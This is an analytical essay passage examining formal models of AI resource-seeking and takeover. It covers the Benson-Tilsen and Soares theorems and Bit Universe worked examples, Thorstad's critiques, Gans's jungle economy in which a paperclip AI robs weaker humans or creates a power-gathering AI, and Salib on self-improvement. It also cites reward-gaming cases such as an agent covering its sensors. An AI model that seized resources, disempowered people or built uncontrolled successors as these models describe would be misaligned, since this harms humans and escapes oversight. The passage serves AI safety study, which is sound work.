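Theorems 2 and 3 guarantee only that the agent takes at least one non-null action in the region, so it might make a single trip to the desert and never return. Benson-Tilsen and Soares introduce their results with a much stronger claim, that "intelligent rational agents will tend to seize all available resources".

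Suppose the desert has room for a million panels. The agent has only three steps and can make only one telescope in each, so a single panel provides all the extra energy it can use. It could build another panel in each of the other two steps and halt with two charged batteries left over. This strategy is also optimal, because the agent would still have three telescopes. The model doesn't determine whether the agent will take more than it needs. The theorems show only that it may take resources it has no use for, although in the general argument before the theorems, Benson-Tilsen and Soares write that an agent will take any action that enlarges its stock unless its utility function gives it a specific reason not to.

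Dividing the region into smaller ones and applying Theorem 2 to each does not always close this gap. Suppose the desert consists of two plots, each with room for one panel that can charge one extra battery, and the agent needs only one extra battery. Theorem 2 applies to the desert as a whole, because the agent makes fewer telescopes without it, but not to either plot separately, because the agent can do equally well with the other one. To prove that every optimal strategy takes from every plot, one would have to show that each plot's resources would improve the result even if the agent already had the resources of all the others.

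Some goals meet this condition. If the agent had unlimited room for telescopes, and enough time and workshops to use every battery, each plot would add to the total. In the Bit Universe, the agent can use almost every unit of energy to improve another region, so it burns nearly everything in a region it is indifferent to. The stronger claim is therefore correct for agents that can always turn more resources into more utility, but not for an agent whose goal can be fully satisfied.

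Bostrom's argument that an agent could keep checking its 32 paperclips does not apply to the regional model, because the agent in that model knows exactly what each action will do and gains nothing by counting again. If the model included uncertainty, an agent with a modest goal might have a reason to keep taking resources, but the three theorems do not cover that case.

The theorems do not constrain the state in which an agent leaves a region, so even an agent that takes a great deal might leave the region habitable. In terms of Thorstad's three claims, Theorem 2 bears on whether an agent will pursue resources at all, but not on whether it will pursue them to the point of disempowering humanity.

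Thorstad makes a related objection to Theorem 3. He expects that a superintelligent agent would sometimes find it worthwhile to move some resources out of the region where people live, since most decision-makers sometimes move resources. But he would find it surprising if the agent were likely to find it worthwhile to take enough to disempower humanity permanently, and he finds no argument for this in the theorems. He considers the conclusion about indifferent agents plausible but already familiar, and gives the example of grinding coffee beans every morning because he cares little for their welfare.

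### Leaving people alone

Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that agents will not leave humans alone unless their utility functions give weight to the state of the regions where humans live. They dispute the view of Frank Tipler, among others, who argues in *AI's Will Save Us All* (2015) that humans can live only in a thin shell of oxygen around a small planet, while AIs will have the whole universe to expand into. He expects AIs to leave the Earth and never look back, much as most of humanity left the East African Rift Valley.

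The comparison is poor, since millions of people live in the Rift Valley today. Tipler also suggests that AIs might take the Moon or Mars apart, so he accepts that they could have a use for a planet's matter. But he is also optimistic because he expects AIs to start out with a non-violent, scientific attitude. If that attitude included concern for people, the AIs would not be indifferent to the Earth, and Theorems 1 and 2 would not apply to them.

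Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply to the argument from abundance. They accept that it may be easier to cool computers in space and to collect sunlight in the asteroid belt, but an agent that uses the asteroid belt can use the Earth as well. They argue that anyone who claims the agent would leave the Earth alone has to show that it would lose more by stripping the biosphere than it would gain.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares find that implausible. By their figures, a square metre of land receives roughly 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and the living matter on an average square metre contains about 100 million joules of chemical energy. Burning all of that matter would yield only as much energy as about ten days of sunlight, so an agent with a long future would gain far more by covering the land with solar panels. Either would be disastrous for the people who live there. The figures don't include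 the resources needed to collect the energy or overcome resistance. On that point, Benson-Tilsen and Soares rely on the fact that humans already obtain a surplus from the Earth with much cruder technology.

The structure of the model supports Benson-Tilsen and Soares's point that an agent can use both Earth and the asteroid belt. The agent acts in every region at every step, so its work in the asteroid belt delays its work on Earth only if both need the same resource. For example, if robots counted as resources and the agent had only a few, sending them to Earth could mean giving up something better in space. Benson-Tilsen and Soares ask their opponents to demonstrate this kind of tradeoff, though an agent able to build more robots might not face it for long.

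But Tipler could also respond that the Earth's resources would be of no further use to the agent. In Theorem 2, *u* is the best the agent can do without the region, and it already includes everything the agent can get from the asteroid belt. If a second desert could supply all the batteries that the workshop can use, *u* would be 3 even without the first desert, and the theorem would give no reason for the agent to go to the first. Abundance elsewhere can therefore remove the agent's reason to take the Earth's resources, even if extracting them takes few resources. But an agent whose utility rises with every additional joule would want the energy of both the asteroid belt and the Earth. Tipler's argument requires that the agent's wants be limited, which he doesn't argue for, and the reply to him assumes that they aren't.

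The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), of which Soares was executive director, stated the conclusion more cautiously in *New paper*, its announcement of the work. It wrote that highly capable agents nearly always try to extract resources from regions they are indifferent to, provided that the resources are useful enough to outweigh what it takes to extract them. An agent might therefore leave a region alone because extraction takes too much or because it has no further use for the resources. This version is closer to Theorem 2 than the claim that an agent would leave people alone only if it cared about them.

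Benson-Tilsen and Soares also expect an agent that does have preferences about a region to interfere heavily with it to bring about the state it prefers. None of the three theorems proves this. If the region would reach the agent's preferred state undisturbed, the agent has no such reason to interfere, though it might still take resources to use elsewhere if the gain were large enough. Thorstad argues that designers choose how much weight the human region gets and could make it large, in which case the agent would move resources into that region from others. Benson-Tilsen and Soares doubt that a large weight would be enough to give the agent suitable preferences, because human preferences are complicated and the agent could value the wrong things about the region. Both claims are about how people will build AI, whereas the theorems take the utility function as given.

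### Trade and force

The other replies concern trade. In his 2007 book *Beyond AI*, J. Storrs Hall suggested that powerful AI systems would behave ethically to benefit from trade and comparative advantage. Comparative advantage is the principle that two parties can both gain from trade, even if one is better at making everything, as long as each concentrates on the goods it can make while giving up the least of other goods.

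Suppose an AI can make 10 telescopes or 10 solar panels a day, or any mixture that adds up to 10. The people in the next region can make only 1 telescope or 5 panels a day. If they trade the AI their 5 panels for 2.5 telescopes, they end up with more telescopes than they could have made. The AI could have made 2.5 panels in the time it spends making those telescopes, so by receiving 5 it gains 2.5 panels a day.

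This compares trading with not trading, but a powerful agent may also be able to seize the other side's property. In this example, trade gains the AI 2.5 panels a day, so an indifferent AI prefers force whenever the seized property would bring it more than that. If it could seize the people's land and machines and use them to make another 10 panels a day at no extra cost, it would gain four times as much as from trade. If it lacked the people's skills and could make only 2 panels a day with what it seized, it would do better to trade. Comparative advantage guarantees a gain from trade, but not that trade is the best way to obtain what the other side has.

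Benson-Tilsen and Soares also conclude from their model that agents will trade and cooperate only as long as this brings them more than they could get by force or other means. This follows directly from the definition of the agent, which chooses the best feasible strategy. The three theorems add little to it, because they don't distinguish between trade and theft. Exchanging telescopes for panels is a non-null action, since it returns panels that the agent didn't put in. An agent that traded peacefully with people forever would therefore satisfy the conclusion of Theorem 2, as would one that robbed them.

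The model also treats people as part of the region they live in. The rules for how the region's state and resource yield change include their reactions, so the agent knows in advance whether they would fight back or burn their stores. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that the model can handle other agents only by assuming that the agent has some general way to predict the results of its actions. Since an agent in this model knows whether it would win a fight, the model cannot represent the AI that Shulman described, which cooperates because it might lose.

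Mark Waser (2008), in *What Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, argues more broadly for cooperation. He calls ethical action an attractor for goal-driven systems, meaning that they tend towards it from many starting points. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept this only where trade and cooperation are the easiest way to get resources from people. They think this is reasonable to assume as long as a machine is not much more powerful than all of humanity together. If the machine gained what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, it might get far more resources by rearranging the region in ways that people couldn't prevent. An agent indifferent to the region would then do so whether or not people could still live there.

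This answers Waser's claim about what is useful to an agent with other goals. But Waser also wanted designers to give machines social motives of their own. He proposed that the definition of intelligence include the desire to live and work together in an inclusive community. In a later paper, *Implementing a Safe “Seed” Self*, he considered giving machines moral emotions that they could no more modify than humans can modify theirs. A machine with such motives would not be indifferent to the region where people live. Whether it took their resources by force would depend on how much it would gain and how much it cared about what happened to those people.

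## The Bit Universe worked by hand

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the regional model with the Bit Universe, which is small enough to follow move by move. In it, an agent takes the resources from a region it cares nothing about and rearranges a region it values.

### The rules

Every region is a string of *m* bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X. The 0s and 1s represent two orderly arrangements of part of a region, and X represents disorder. Energy is the only resource. At each time step the agent can do either or both of these things in each region:

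- burn one bit that is 0 or 1, which yields one unit of energy and turns the bit into an X permanently;
- flip one bit from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, which uses up one unit of energy.

The agent gives each region a weight of zero or more. A region's utility is its weight multiplied by the number of 1s it contains at the end. Neither a 0 nor an X adds utility, but the agent can burn a 0 or turn it into a 1, whereas an X is useless. Burning takes no energy, so every unburned bit offers a free lunch.

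### A region with no weight

Benson-Tilsen and Soares give no numerical example. The illustrative strings and sums below follow their rules but don't come from their paper.

Suppose there are three regions of four bits each. People live in region *h*, which starts as 0110 and has weight 0. Regions *a* and *b* start as 0011 and 0101, and each has weight 1. The agent starts with no energy and a utility of 4.

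If the agent leaves *h* alone, all its energy has to come from *a* and *b*. Burning a 1 there to flip a 0 leaves the number of 1s unchanged, while burning a 0 to flip another 0 adds a 1. The agent therefore burns two of the four 0s and uses the energy to flip the other two, so both regions end as X111 and utility is 6.

The agent does better by burning *h*:

| Step | Action | *h* | *a* | *b* | Energy left | Utility |
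|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0110 | 0011 | 0101 | 0 | 4 |
| 1 | Burn a bit in *h* | X110 | 0011 | 0101 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | Burn a bit in *h*, flip one in *a* | XX10 | 1011 | 0101 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | Burn a bit in *h*, flip one in *a* | XXX0 | 1111 | 0101 | 1 | 6 |
| 4 | Burn a bit in *h*, flip one in *b* | XXXX | 1111 | 1101 | 1 | 7 |
| 5 | Flip a bit in *b* | XXXX | 1111 | 1111 | 0 | 8 |

Both regions that matter to the agent are now full of 1s, so the highest utility it can reach is 8. Theorem 2 applies because the highest utility without *h* is 6.

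Thorstad states the rules differently in his 2024 paper, where only 1s yield energy and the agent adds up its utility over every time step. Changing the energy rule alone would lower the two results from 6 and 8 to 4 and 6, and the agent could not burn the 0s in *h*. None of his objections depends on this difference, and all the sums here use the original rules.

### Why the agent burns all the bits, or all but one

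In the general case, *h* has weight 0, the agent cares about every other region, and those regions together contain at least *m* 0s. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that every optimal strategy then burns all the bits in *h* or all but one.

To see why, suppose an optimal strategy ended with two unburned bits in *h*. If any 0 remained in another region, the agent could raise its utility by burning one of those bits and flipping that 0, so the strategy would not have been optimal.

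If no 0 remained elsewhere, the agent must have flipped or burned at least *m* of them. The energy from *h* was enough to flip only *m* − 2, so the agent must also have burned a bit outside *h*. It could have burned one of the spare bits instead. If the bit it saved was a 1, utility would be higher. If it was a 0, the agent could burn the second spare bit for the energy to flip it. Utility would rise either way, so no optimal strategy leaves two bits of *h* unburned.

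With only one spare bit, the agent may not have enough energy for that last flip. Suppose that *b* starts as 0100, so there are five 0s and three 1s outside *h*. Burning all four bits in *h* lets the agent flip four of the five 0s, for a utility of 7. It can also get 7 by burning three bits in *h* and one 0 outside *h*, then flipping the remaining four 0s, which leaves one bit of *h* unburned.

The requirement of at least *m* 0s elsewhere ensures that the agent uses up *h* before it has everything it wants. The agent's goal is satiable, since it can't want more 1s than there are bits. If *a* started as 1111 and *b* as 0111, the agent would need only one bit from *h* to reach 8, and burning the other three would add nothing.

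The proof also works only if the agent starts with no energy, a condition that Benson-Tilsen and Soares do not list. If the agent in the example started with four units, it could flip every 0 in *a* and *b* without touching *h*. Because the proof lets the agent add moves to the end of a strategy, it also assumes that there is no deadline.

### Giving the region a weight

Now let *h* have a weight *w* above zero, so that each 1 there adds *w* to utility. Burning all of *h* still yields a utility of 8. The agent could instead keep the two 1s in *h* and burn only the two 0s. If it also burned one 0 in *a* or *b*, it would have three units of energy, enough to flip the three 0s left outside *h*. That yields seven 1s outside *h* and two inside, for a utility of 7 + 2*w*. The agent burns the 1s in *h* if 8 > 7 + 2*w*, that is, if *w* is below 0.5.

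Theorem 3, which covers agents that do care about a region, gives the same threshold here. The utility of *h* can range from 0 to 4*w*, so the theorem's condition is 8 > 6 + 4*w*, which holds when *w* is below 0.5. The match depends on the starting string. If *h* began as 0000, the theorem's condition would still hold only when *w* is below 0.5, but the agent would burn all of *h* at any *w* below 1, because ending with a single 1 in *h* would yield at most 7 + *w*.

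With *h* starting as 0110, the best strategies are:

| Weight of *h* | Final state of *h* | 1s in *a* and *b* | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | XXXX | 8 | 8 |
| Between 0.5 and 1 | X11X | 7 | 7 + 2*w* |
| Above 1 | 1111 | 5 | 5 + 4*w* |

At *w* = 2 the agent burns three 0s in *a* and *b*, which gives it three units of energy. It spends two on turning the 0s in *h* into 1s and the third on turning the last 0 outside *h* into a 1, for a utility of 13. Energy now flows into the region where people live. But the agent still changes that region, and would do so at any weight, because leaving *h* at 0110 yields 6 + 2*w*, which is 1 less than the agent gets by burning the two 0s there.

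Flipping a bit is a null action in the regional model, because the agent gets no resources back. The three theorems are about non-null actions, so they don't cover what happens to *h* at *w* = 2. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove separately that if *h* has any positive weight, an optimal strategy leaves at most one 0 in *h*, since an agent that had left two could burn one and use the energy to flip the other.

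"Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals" concludes that "whatever *A*'s values are, it does not leave region *h* alone", where *A* is the agent. This is slightly too strong. If *h* had started as 1111, an agent with *w* above 0.5 would have left every bit as it was. The agent leaves a region alone if the region is already in the state the agent likes best and is worth more to it in that state than as fuel.

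What the agent takes from a region depends on more than the region's weight. Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe a case with three regions of one bit each. Suppose the regions have weights 1, 2 and 3 and the bits are 1, 0 and 0. The agent wants to flip the 0 in the region with weight 3, and it must burn another bit to get the energy. If it burns the 1, it ends with a utility of 3. If it burns the 0 in the region with weight 2, it keeps the 1 and ends with a utility of 4. It therefore burns the bit in the region with weight 2, even though it values that region more than the one with weight 1, because the 0 adds nothing to its utility. The region's higher weight would not protect people who lived there and were fond of the 0.

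### Who chooses the weight

The threshold of 0.5 matters only if there is reason to expect a low weight. Thorstad finds no such reason in the paper, and he expects designers to make the weight large. He calls the wider fault designer neutrality, meaning that a model assumes little or nothing about the people who build the agent. Such a model can show that designers need to use some judgement, but it can't show what will happen when they do, which is what people want to know.

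The Bit Universe partly supports him. One burned bit powers only one flip, so if *h* has a higher weight than every other region, the agent has no reason to burn a 1 in *h* to flip a 0 elsewhere, however many other regions there are. But if one burned bit powered ten flips, and there were plenty of 0s to flip in regions of weight 1, *w* would have to exceed 10. The weight needed to protect people therefore depends on how much the agent can achieve elsewhere with what it takes from them. Designers might not know this in advance, particularly if the agent later invented better technology.

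In his 2026 paper, Thorstad describes a related danger he calls rapid swamping, in which an agent values some other goal so much that the progress it could feasibly make would outweigh the harm of disempowering humanity. He also describes catastrophic underweighting, in which the agent gives human disempowerment far too little weight. He accepts that training will produce agents whose goals are somewhat wrong, but he sees no good argument that the errors will be this large.

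He considers two ways training can go wrong. Designers may reward something that only roughly matches what they want. In one experiment, an agent rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering them. An agent may also learn a goal that works in training but fails elsewhere. One agent that learned to open chests with keys collected keys and ignored the chests when it was somewhere with many keys.

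Thorstad replies that many such examples involve very simple systems. He told GPT-4o, which he describes as far from the best language model, to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave moral reasons. This is some evidence that designers no longer have to write every goal as a crude formula. But the question had an unusually obvious answer, and the reply is much weaker evidence about what a system would do when it had something to gain.

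### Familiar trade-offs and ways to block them

Thorstad also thinks the result restates an old philosophical problem, how to divide resources between individuals, nations, generations and species. One well-known difficulty is Robert Nozick's utility monster, a being that gets so much more out of resources than anyone else that a maximiser would give it everything. The most heavily weighted region in the Bit Universe is a small utility monster, although it needs nothing more once all its bits are 1s.

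According to Thorstad, the model could add to this literature in two ways. It could show that superintelligent agents would have new kinds of harmful trade-offs open to them, or that they would differ in some relevant way from the decision-makers philosophers usually discuss. He finds neither in the paper. He is objecting to the result's novelty, but a familiar trade-off can still be dangerous if a very powerful agent makes it.

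The older literature also contains ways to block bad trade-offs, such as putting an upper bound on utility, which Thorstad mentions. The agent's utility in the Bit Universe is already bounded. When *h* has no weight, the maximum is 8, and the agent burns *h* to reach it. A bound would remove the reason to burn *h* in this example only if it were 6 or lower, since the agent can get 6 without burning *h*.

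Another is a side-constraint, a rule that the agent may not break however much it would gain. Suppose the rule forbids burning any bit in *h*. An agent with *w* = 0 then settles for 6, and *h* can stay as it is. An agent with *w* = 2 still changes *h* to 1111 by flipping bits, which the rule allows. A rule against changing any bit in *h* would stop both agents. The rule has to cover every way of bringing about the unwanted result, as with Omohundro's robot and the cash machine.

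Thorstad suggests a simpler safeguard. The agent estimates the probability, γ, that people would judge an act not to be morally catastrophic, and multiplies the act's utility by γ or γ². Suppose *h* has weight 0 and leaving it alone has a γ of 1. Burning *h* is then worth 8γ and leaving it alone is worth 6, so the agent burns *h* only if γ is above 0.75. With γ², the threshold is about 0.87.

The protection weakens as the agent has more to gain. If burning *h* were worth 80 instead of 8, the agent would do it at any γ above 0.075, even when people would very probably consider it a catastrophe. Thorstad's other version avoids this problem by having the agent ignore every act whose γ is below a fixed threshold, whatever its utility. Both versions rely on the agent to estimate people's judgements accurately. Thorstad concedes there is probably much to say in reply, but he thinks any reply would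 go far beyond what the model establishes.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares don't rule out such safeguards. They recommend either avoiding powerful agents that maximise a utility function or giving the agent goals with the right incentives, but say that nobody yet knows how to do this reliably. One proposal they discuss is Herbert Simon's satisficer, an agent that carries out any plan whose expected utility passes a set level. A satisficer that required only 6 might leave *h* alone, but it might also burn all of *h*, since that plan's utility of 8 passes too. They add that a satisficer could easily pass the level by building a powerful goal-directed assistant, which need not be a satisficer itself.

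### A clever agent with simple values

An agent that could overpower humanity would need to be a very good planner, yet the agent in the Bit Universe cares only about the number of 1s. Thorstad calls this combination the wise fool problem. He argues that if Benson-Tilsen and Soares think superintelligent agents would have such simple preferences, they need to explain why. He also argues that if they allow that the agents could be sophisticated enough to use the safeguards above, they lose their reason to expect anything worse than the trade-offs philosophers already know about.

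He adds that the agent is amoral, because it neither represents nor responds to whatever makes its trade-offs wrong. He cites evidence that existing AI systems can reproduce many human moral judgements, so he thinks we shouldn't assume without argument that a superintelligent agent would fail to understand why disempowering humanity is wrong. Benson-Tilsen and Soares could answer that the trade-offs are morally right. But some philosophers count only bad outcomes as existential catastrophes, and by that definition the model would no longer describe one.

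Even if the agent learned that the people in *h* prefer 0110, it would still make the same moves, because its utility function counts 1s and has no term for what people prefer. Thorstad distinguishes moral understanding from moral motivation and says that a lack of motivation needs an argument too. In the Bit Universe, the agent's lack of moral motivation is an assumption built into its utility function.

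### The reply that a valued region still changes

Benson-Tilsen and Soares doubt that a large weight would be enough, which is the paper's best reply to Thorstad's point about weights. People who wanted 0110 get 1111 at *w* = 2, and they would get the same at *w* = 200. A larger weight makes the agent try harder to produce its own favourite state. Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that human preferences are complicated and independent of the agent's, and that the agent pushes the region to an extreme.

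If people's favourite string had no connection with the agent's, the chance of a match would be 1 in 16 for four bits and about 1 in a million for twenty. However, designers who wanted to please the people in *h* wouldn't choose the agent's favourite string at random. The regional model allows any utility function for a region, including one that adds *w* for every bit that matches 0110. With that function, leaving *h* alone yields 6 + 4*w*, burning two of its bits yields 7 + 2*w*, and burning all of them yields 8. If *w* is above 0.5, the agent leaves *h* unchanged.

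The reply therefore shows that designers need to choose both the right thing to value and a large enough weight, but not that they will choose badly. Thorstad points out that the claims about the complexity and independence of human preferences go well beyond the theorems, and that the paper doesn't argue for them in detail.

How much a mistake matters depends on what the bits represent. If the designers wrote 0111 when people wanted 0110, an agent with *w* = 2 would change only the last bit. That bit might represent the colour of the street lamps or the oxygen in the air. The original agent, which counts 1s, changes two bits at the same weight, but it burns none of the region and brings in energy from outside. The people in *h* don't get what they wanted, but the Bit Universe doesn't determine whether they have lost control of their future.

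## Gans's economy in which the strong take from the weak

The people in the Bit Universe never act, so nobody competes with the agent for the bits. Economists have long modelled agents who want the same goods, but they usually assume property rights, so an agent can get someone else's goods only by trading for them. Piccione and Rubinstein (2007) removed that assumption in *Equilibrium in the Jungle*, and Joshua Gans later put a paperclip-making AI into the economy they described.

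### An economy without property rights

In the jungle economy, agents are strictly ranked by strength, everyone knows the ranking, and a stronger agent can take anything a weaker one has. Taking uses up no resources, agents can't join forces, and the model doesn't explain where strength comes from. Each agent prefers more goods to fewer, up to a limit on what it can consume.

A jungle equilibrium is a division of the goods in which no agent wants to take anything from someone weaker or from the goods nobody holds. Piccione and Rubinstein construct one to prove that it always exists. The strongest agent takes the goods it likes best, the next strongest chooses from what remains, and so on down the ranking. Each agent then has the best selection from what the stronger agents left, so it can't gain by taking from anyone weaker.

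The following numbers are an illustration and don't come from their article. Three agents share 10 units of grain. From strongest to weakest, they can consume at most 4, 5 and 6 units. The strongest takes 4, the middle agent takes 5, and the weakest gets the remaining unit. A division of 4, 3 and 3 wouldn't last, because the middle agent would take 2 units from the weakest.

| Limit of the strongest agent | Strongest gets | Middle gets | Weakest gets |
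|---|---|---|---|
| 4 units | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| 7 units | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| No limit | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The weaker agents' shares depend on how much the stronger ones can use, not on how much stronger they are. Piccione and Rubinstein acknowledge that without limits on consumption the strongest agent gets everything, and they defend the limits by arguing that people can physically consume only so much. They accept that the desire for wealth may have no bound, but attribute this to a wish for influence, display or status, which they think a model shouldn't treat like hunger. This defence may not apply to machines. Bostrom argued that an AI with no interest in status could still find a use for nearly any amount of matter.

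Under standard assumptions, the jungle equilibrium is also unique and efficient, meaning that no other division would make one agent better off without making another worse off. Efficiency is a weak reason to favor a division, since it also holds when the strongest agent takes all 10 units.

### An AI at the top of the ranking

In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Gans adds one AI to a jungle of humans whose strengths run from 0 to 1. The AI starts with no resources and gets utility only from making paperclips. Gans also uses a later extension of the model in which a strong agent can rob many weaker ones at once. He reissued the paper as a working paper in 2018, and *AI & Society* published a version in 2026.

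**Proposition 1.** Suppose the AI is stronger than every human and would still gain from a little more even if it had almost all the economy's resources. Then in the only equilibrium, the AI takes everything.

Gans omits the proof as trivial. If a human held anything, the AI could take it without giving anything up and make more paperclips, so that division would not be an equilibrium.

In the regional model, Theorem 2 guaranteed only that the agent takes something. Proposition 1 reaches the stronger conclusion because it assumes that the AI has a use for the last unit. Gans points out that an AI that could use less would leave some resources for people. The loss would not be shared equally. If an AI that can use only 3 units joins the three agents with limits of 4, 5 and 6, it takes 3 and the others get 4, 3 and 0, so the strongest human loses nothing while the weakest loses everything.

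A paperclip factory can use only certain metals, so with present technology an AI could not use most of the world's resources. Gans therefore lets the AI do research to increase the amount it can use. If it spends θ units on research, it can use *r*(θ) units in total, which leaves *r*(θ) − θ for paperclips. It keeps investing until one more unit of research would make only one more unit usable, or until it can use everything.

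Suppose there are 10 units and *r*(θ) = 4√θ. The AI spends 4 units on research, which lets it exploit 8, and turns the other 4 into paperclips. It leaves 2 units alone because making them usable would take more than 2 units of extra research. If research were 50% more productive, so that *r*(θ) = 6√θ, the AI would spend about 2.8 units and exploit all 10. An AI's present limits therefore do little to protect people if it can remove them with little research.

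### Paying for power

Proposition 1 assumes that the AI is already the strongest agent. Gans next supposes that it starts with a strength of 0 and must spend resources to become stronger, whether by learning to trade cleverly or by developing weapons. Reaching strength *y* takes *c*(*y*) units of resources, and each further increase takes at least as much as the one before. In return, the AI gets everything held by humans weaker than *y*, where a human of strength *s* holds *f*(*s*).

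**Proposition 2.** If *f*(*s*) is greater than *c*′(*s*) at every level of strength, the AI acquires enough power to take everything.

Here *c*′(*s*) is the rate at which the cost of power rises at strength *s*. The condition means that each human has more to steal than it costs to become strong enough to rob them. The AI must also still be able to use what it steals. Gans gives another sufficient condition, that the gain from robbing one more human, minus the cost, never rises with strength and is positive for the strongest human. This is a special case of the proposition's condition, because the net gain must then be positive for every human.

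Suppose humans hold 10 units, spread evenly, so that *f*(*s*) = 10. If *c*(*y*) = 4*y*², the marginal cost of power never exceeds 8, which is less than *f*(*s*), so the AI robs everyone and has 6 units left for paperclips. If *c*(*y*) = 10*y*², it stops at a strength of 0.5, where it has stolen 5 units and spent 2.5. It could overpower the stronger half as well, but it would then have spent all 10 units it stole.

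The AI also has to fund each increase in strength from what it has already taken. This can stop it even when a complete takeover would be profitable. Suppose stronger humans are much richer, with *f*(*s*) = 30*s*², and that *c*(*y*) = 4*y*². Robbing everyone would bring in 10 units and require spending 4. But a strength of 0.2 requires 0.16 units, and the humans below that level hold only 0.08 units in total, so an AI with nothing can't begin. A loan of 0.1 units, or 1% of all resources, would be enough to cover the shortfall. Gans notes that philosophers usually imagine an AI starting out by persuading people or selling them services.

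Two features of the jungle affect how far these results apply to people. First, its humans can't form coalitions. When the AI has robbed the weaker half, the stronger half does nothing, although real people would probably combine against a thief who was coming for them next. That would make power harder to gain. Second, Gans puts no limit on what the humans can use, and doesn't explain why the strongest of them hasn't already robbed the rest. Limits on use, like those in the original jungle, would explain this. Laws would too, but then the AI would also have to overcome the laws.

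### Why the AI might decline to seek power

So far the AI gains power simply by spending resources. Gans then makes two assumptions about how it would do so:

- An AI can improve itself only by employing other AIs with specific goals.
- Becoming more powerful requires an AI that specialises in gathering power.

He bases these on the advantages of specialisation, which the computing pioneer Charles Babbage extended from manual to mental work in 1832.

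Gans says that an agent faces a control problem when it can switch on an AI that has different interests, will become stronger than the agent, and wants more resources than the agent and everyone weaker hold together. People face this problem with a paperclip AI, and the paperclip AI, whose strength is 0, faces it with a power-gathering AI.

**Proposition 3.** Under the two assumptions, an AI that does not itself specialise in gathering power will not switch on one that does.

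In the proof, the power-gathering AI's only goal is to maximise its power, so it would take the resources of the paperclip AI that created it and spend everything it had on that goal. A rule that made it hand over whatever it didn't need wouldn't help, because it would need everything. The paperclip AI would then make no paperclips, so it prefers to make a few from what it can get by trade rather than create the power-gathering AI.

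The paperclip AI can still switch on research AIs. They have no power, so it can withhold resources from them, and they share its reason not to create a power-gathering AI. This argument depends on a clear distinction between research and power. Gans counts turning wood into metal as research and tearing down buildings for their metal as power, but a research AI looking for a cheaper way to process metal might also discover a better weapon.

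Gans concludes that the AI would obtain resources only through voluntary trade, and that its existence therefore could not make humans worse off. The second conclusion doesn't follow from the first, because although people who sell steel to the AI gain from the sale, its purchases could raise the price for everyone else who needs steel.

### What the restraint depends on

Specialisation gives an AI reason to prefer a specialist, but it doesn't prevent the AI from gathering power itself. Suppose humans hold 10 units evenly, and a paperclip AI working alone would have to use twice as many resources to gain power as a specialist, so that *c*(*y*) = 8*y*² instead of 4*y*². Its best option would be to rob the weakest 62.5% of humans, leaving it with about 3.1 units after subtracting the resources it used. If it could get only 1 unit by trade, it would choose robbery, even though a specialist could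 have taken everything.

Gans recognises that Proposition 2 would apply again if an AI could learn new skills while remaining committed to its original goal, and he says he can't determine in the paper whether it could. In a 2017 post on his blog Digitopoly, *Can a superintelligence self-regulate and not destroy us?*, he suggests that an AI might also fear changing its own goals by accident while modifying itself. This would give it a reason for restraint without a separate agent, but his formal result doesn't cover that case.

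The restraint also depends on the paperclip AI being unable to control an AI it creates. The paperclip AI might try to build a power-gathering AI whose only purpose was to supply it with resources. Gans replies that such an AI could never be certain its work was finished. Because switching itself off would be irreversible, it would stay on and keep gathering power as long as it thought it might be needed again, using resources that the paperclip AI wanted for paperclips.

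This reply shows that their interests might differ, but Proposition 3 requires that the paperclip AI end up worse off than if it had traded. Suppose the power-gathering AI takes all 10 units, spends 4 on becoming strong enough, keeps 3 in case of trouble and hands over 3. The paperclip AI has lost control, but it has three times what it would have gained by trading.

Gans also asks for too much certainty. According to the blog post, the paperclip AI has to be 100% certain that it can keep control. Gans (2018), in *AI and the paperclip problem*, similarly says that the apocalypse might happen if AIs can "just do it" or can solve the control problem with perfect confidence. An agent that maximises expected utility doesn't need perfect confidence. Let *q* be the probability that the power-gathering AI will be loyal and deliver the full 6 units, and suppose that a disloyal one would leave its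 creator with nothing. If trade would bring in 1 unit and utility rises in proportion to resources, the paperclip AI creates it when

6*q* > 1,

that is, when *q* is above about 17%. As with the confined AI that Salamon described, a risk-averse AI would need better odds, and one with no use for more than 1 unit would never take the risk. The threshold falls as the prize grows, so where taking over is most profitable, the AI needs the least confidence to try it.

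Competition could lower the threshold further. Gans's economy has only one AI, so the paperclip AI keeps its resources as long as it doesn't create a power-gathering AI. If it expected a rival to create one anyway, it might expect to lose everything by waiting, and then any chance of creating a loyal one would be worth taking.

A person can also bypass the whole argument by building a power-gathering AI directly. Gans considers this the greater danger.

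### Salib's case for restraint without Gans's assumptions

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, law professor Salib (2024) calls Gans's assumptions contestable and argues that many AIs would avoid improving themselves even if they could give a successor their own goal. An AI rewarded only for the paperclips it makes itself could copy that goal into a more capable AI, but the successor would aim to make its own paperclips, so it would compete with its creator for metal.

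Salib argues that having both systems serve one shared objective may not prevent this rivalry, because training can produce a goal that differs from the one it rewards. An AI rewarded for making paperclips might come to value bending metal. Its successor, trained on the same objective, might discover that casting is more efficient and come to value casting instead. The successor would make more paperclips, but the first AI would consider it a failure because it doesn't value bending metal.

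An AI might instead make exact copies of itself, without further training. Training usually rewards a system for what that system does, so Salib expects the AI's goal to refer to its own output, which would make each copy a competitor. He sees less risk in an AI running itself on faster hardware. But building the hardware could take many actions that people might notice, and running much faster might still change the AI's priorities.

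Salib allows that AIs might eventually solve these problems. He considers three abilities: improving itself, recognising the danger in doing so, and ensuring that an improved version keeps the original's goals. An AI could develop these in any of six orders. In the three where it recognises the danger before it can preserve its goals, it pauses at some point. In the other three, it improves itself as far as it can without pausing. He thinks the most likely order is recognising the danger, then being able to improve, then being able to preserve goals, partly because an AI has to understand the danger before it can solve it. He therefore predicts a pause at roughly human-level ability, if the decision is up to the AIs.

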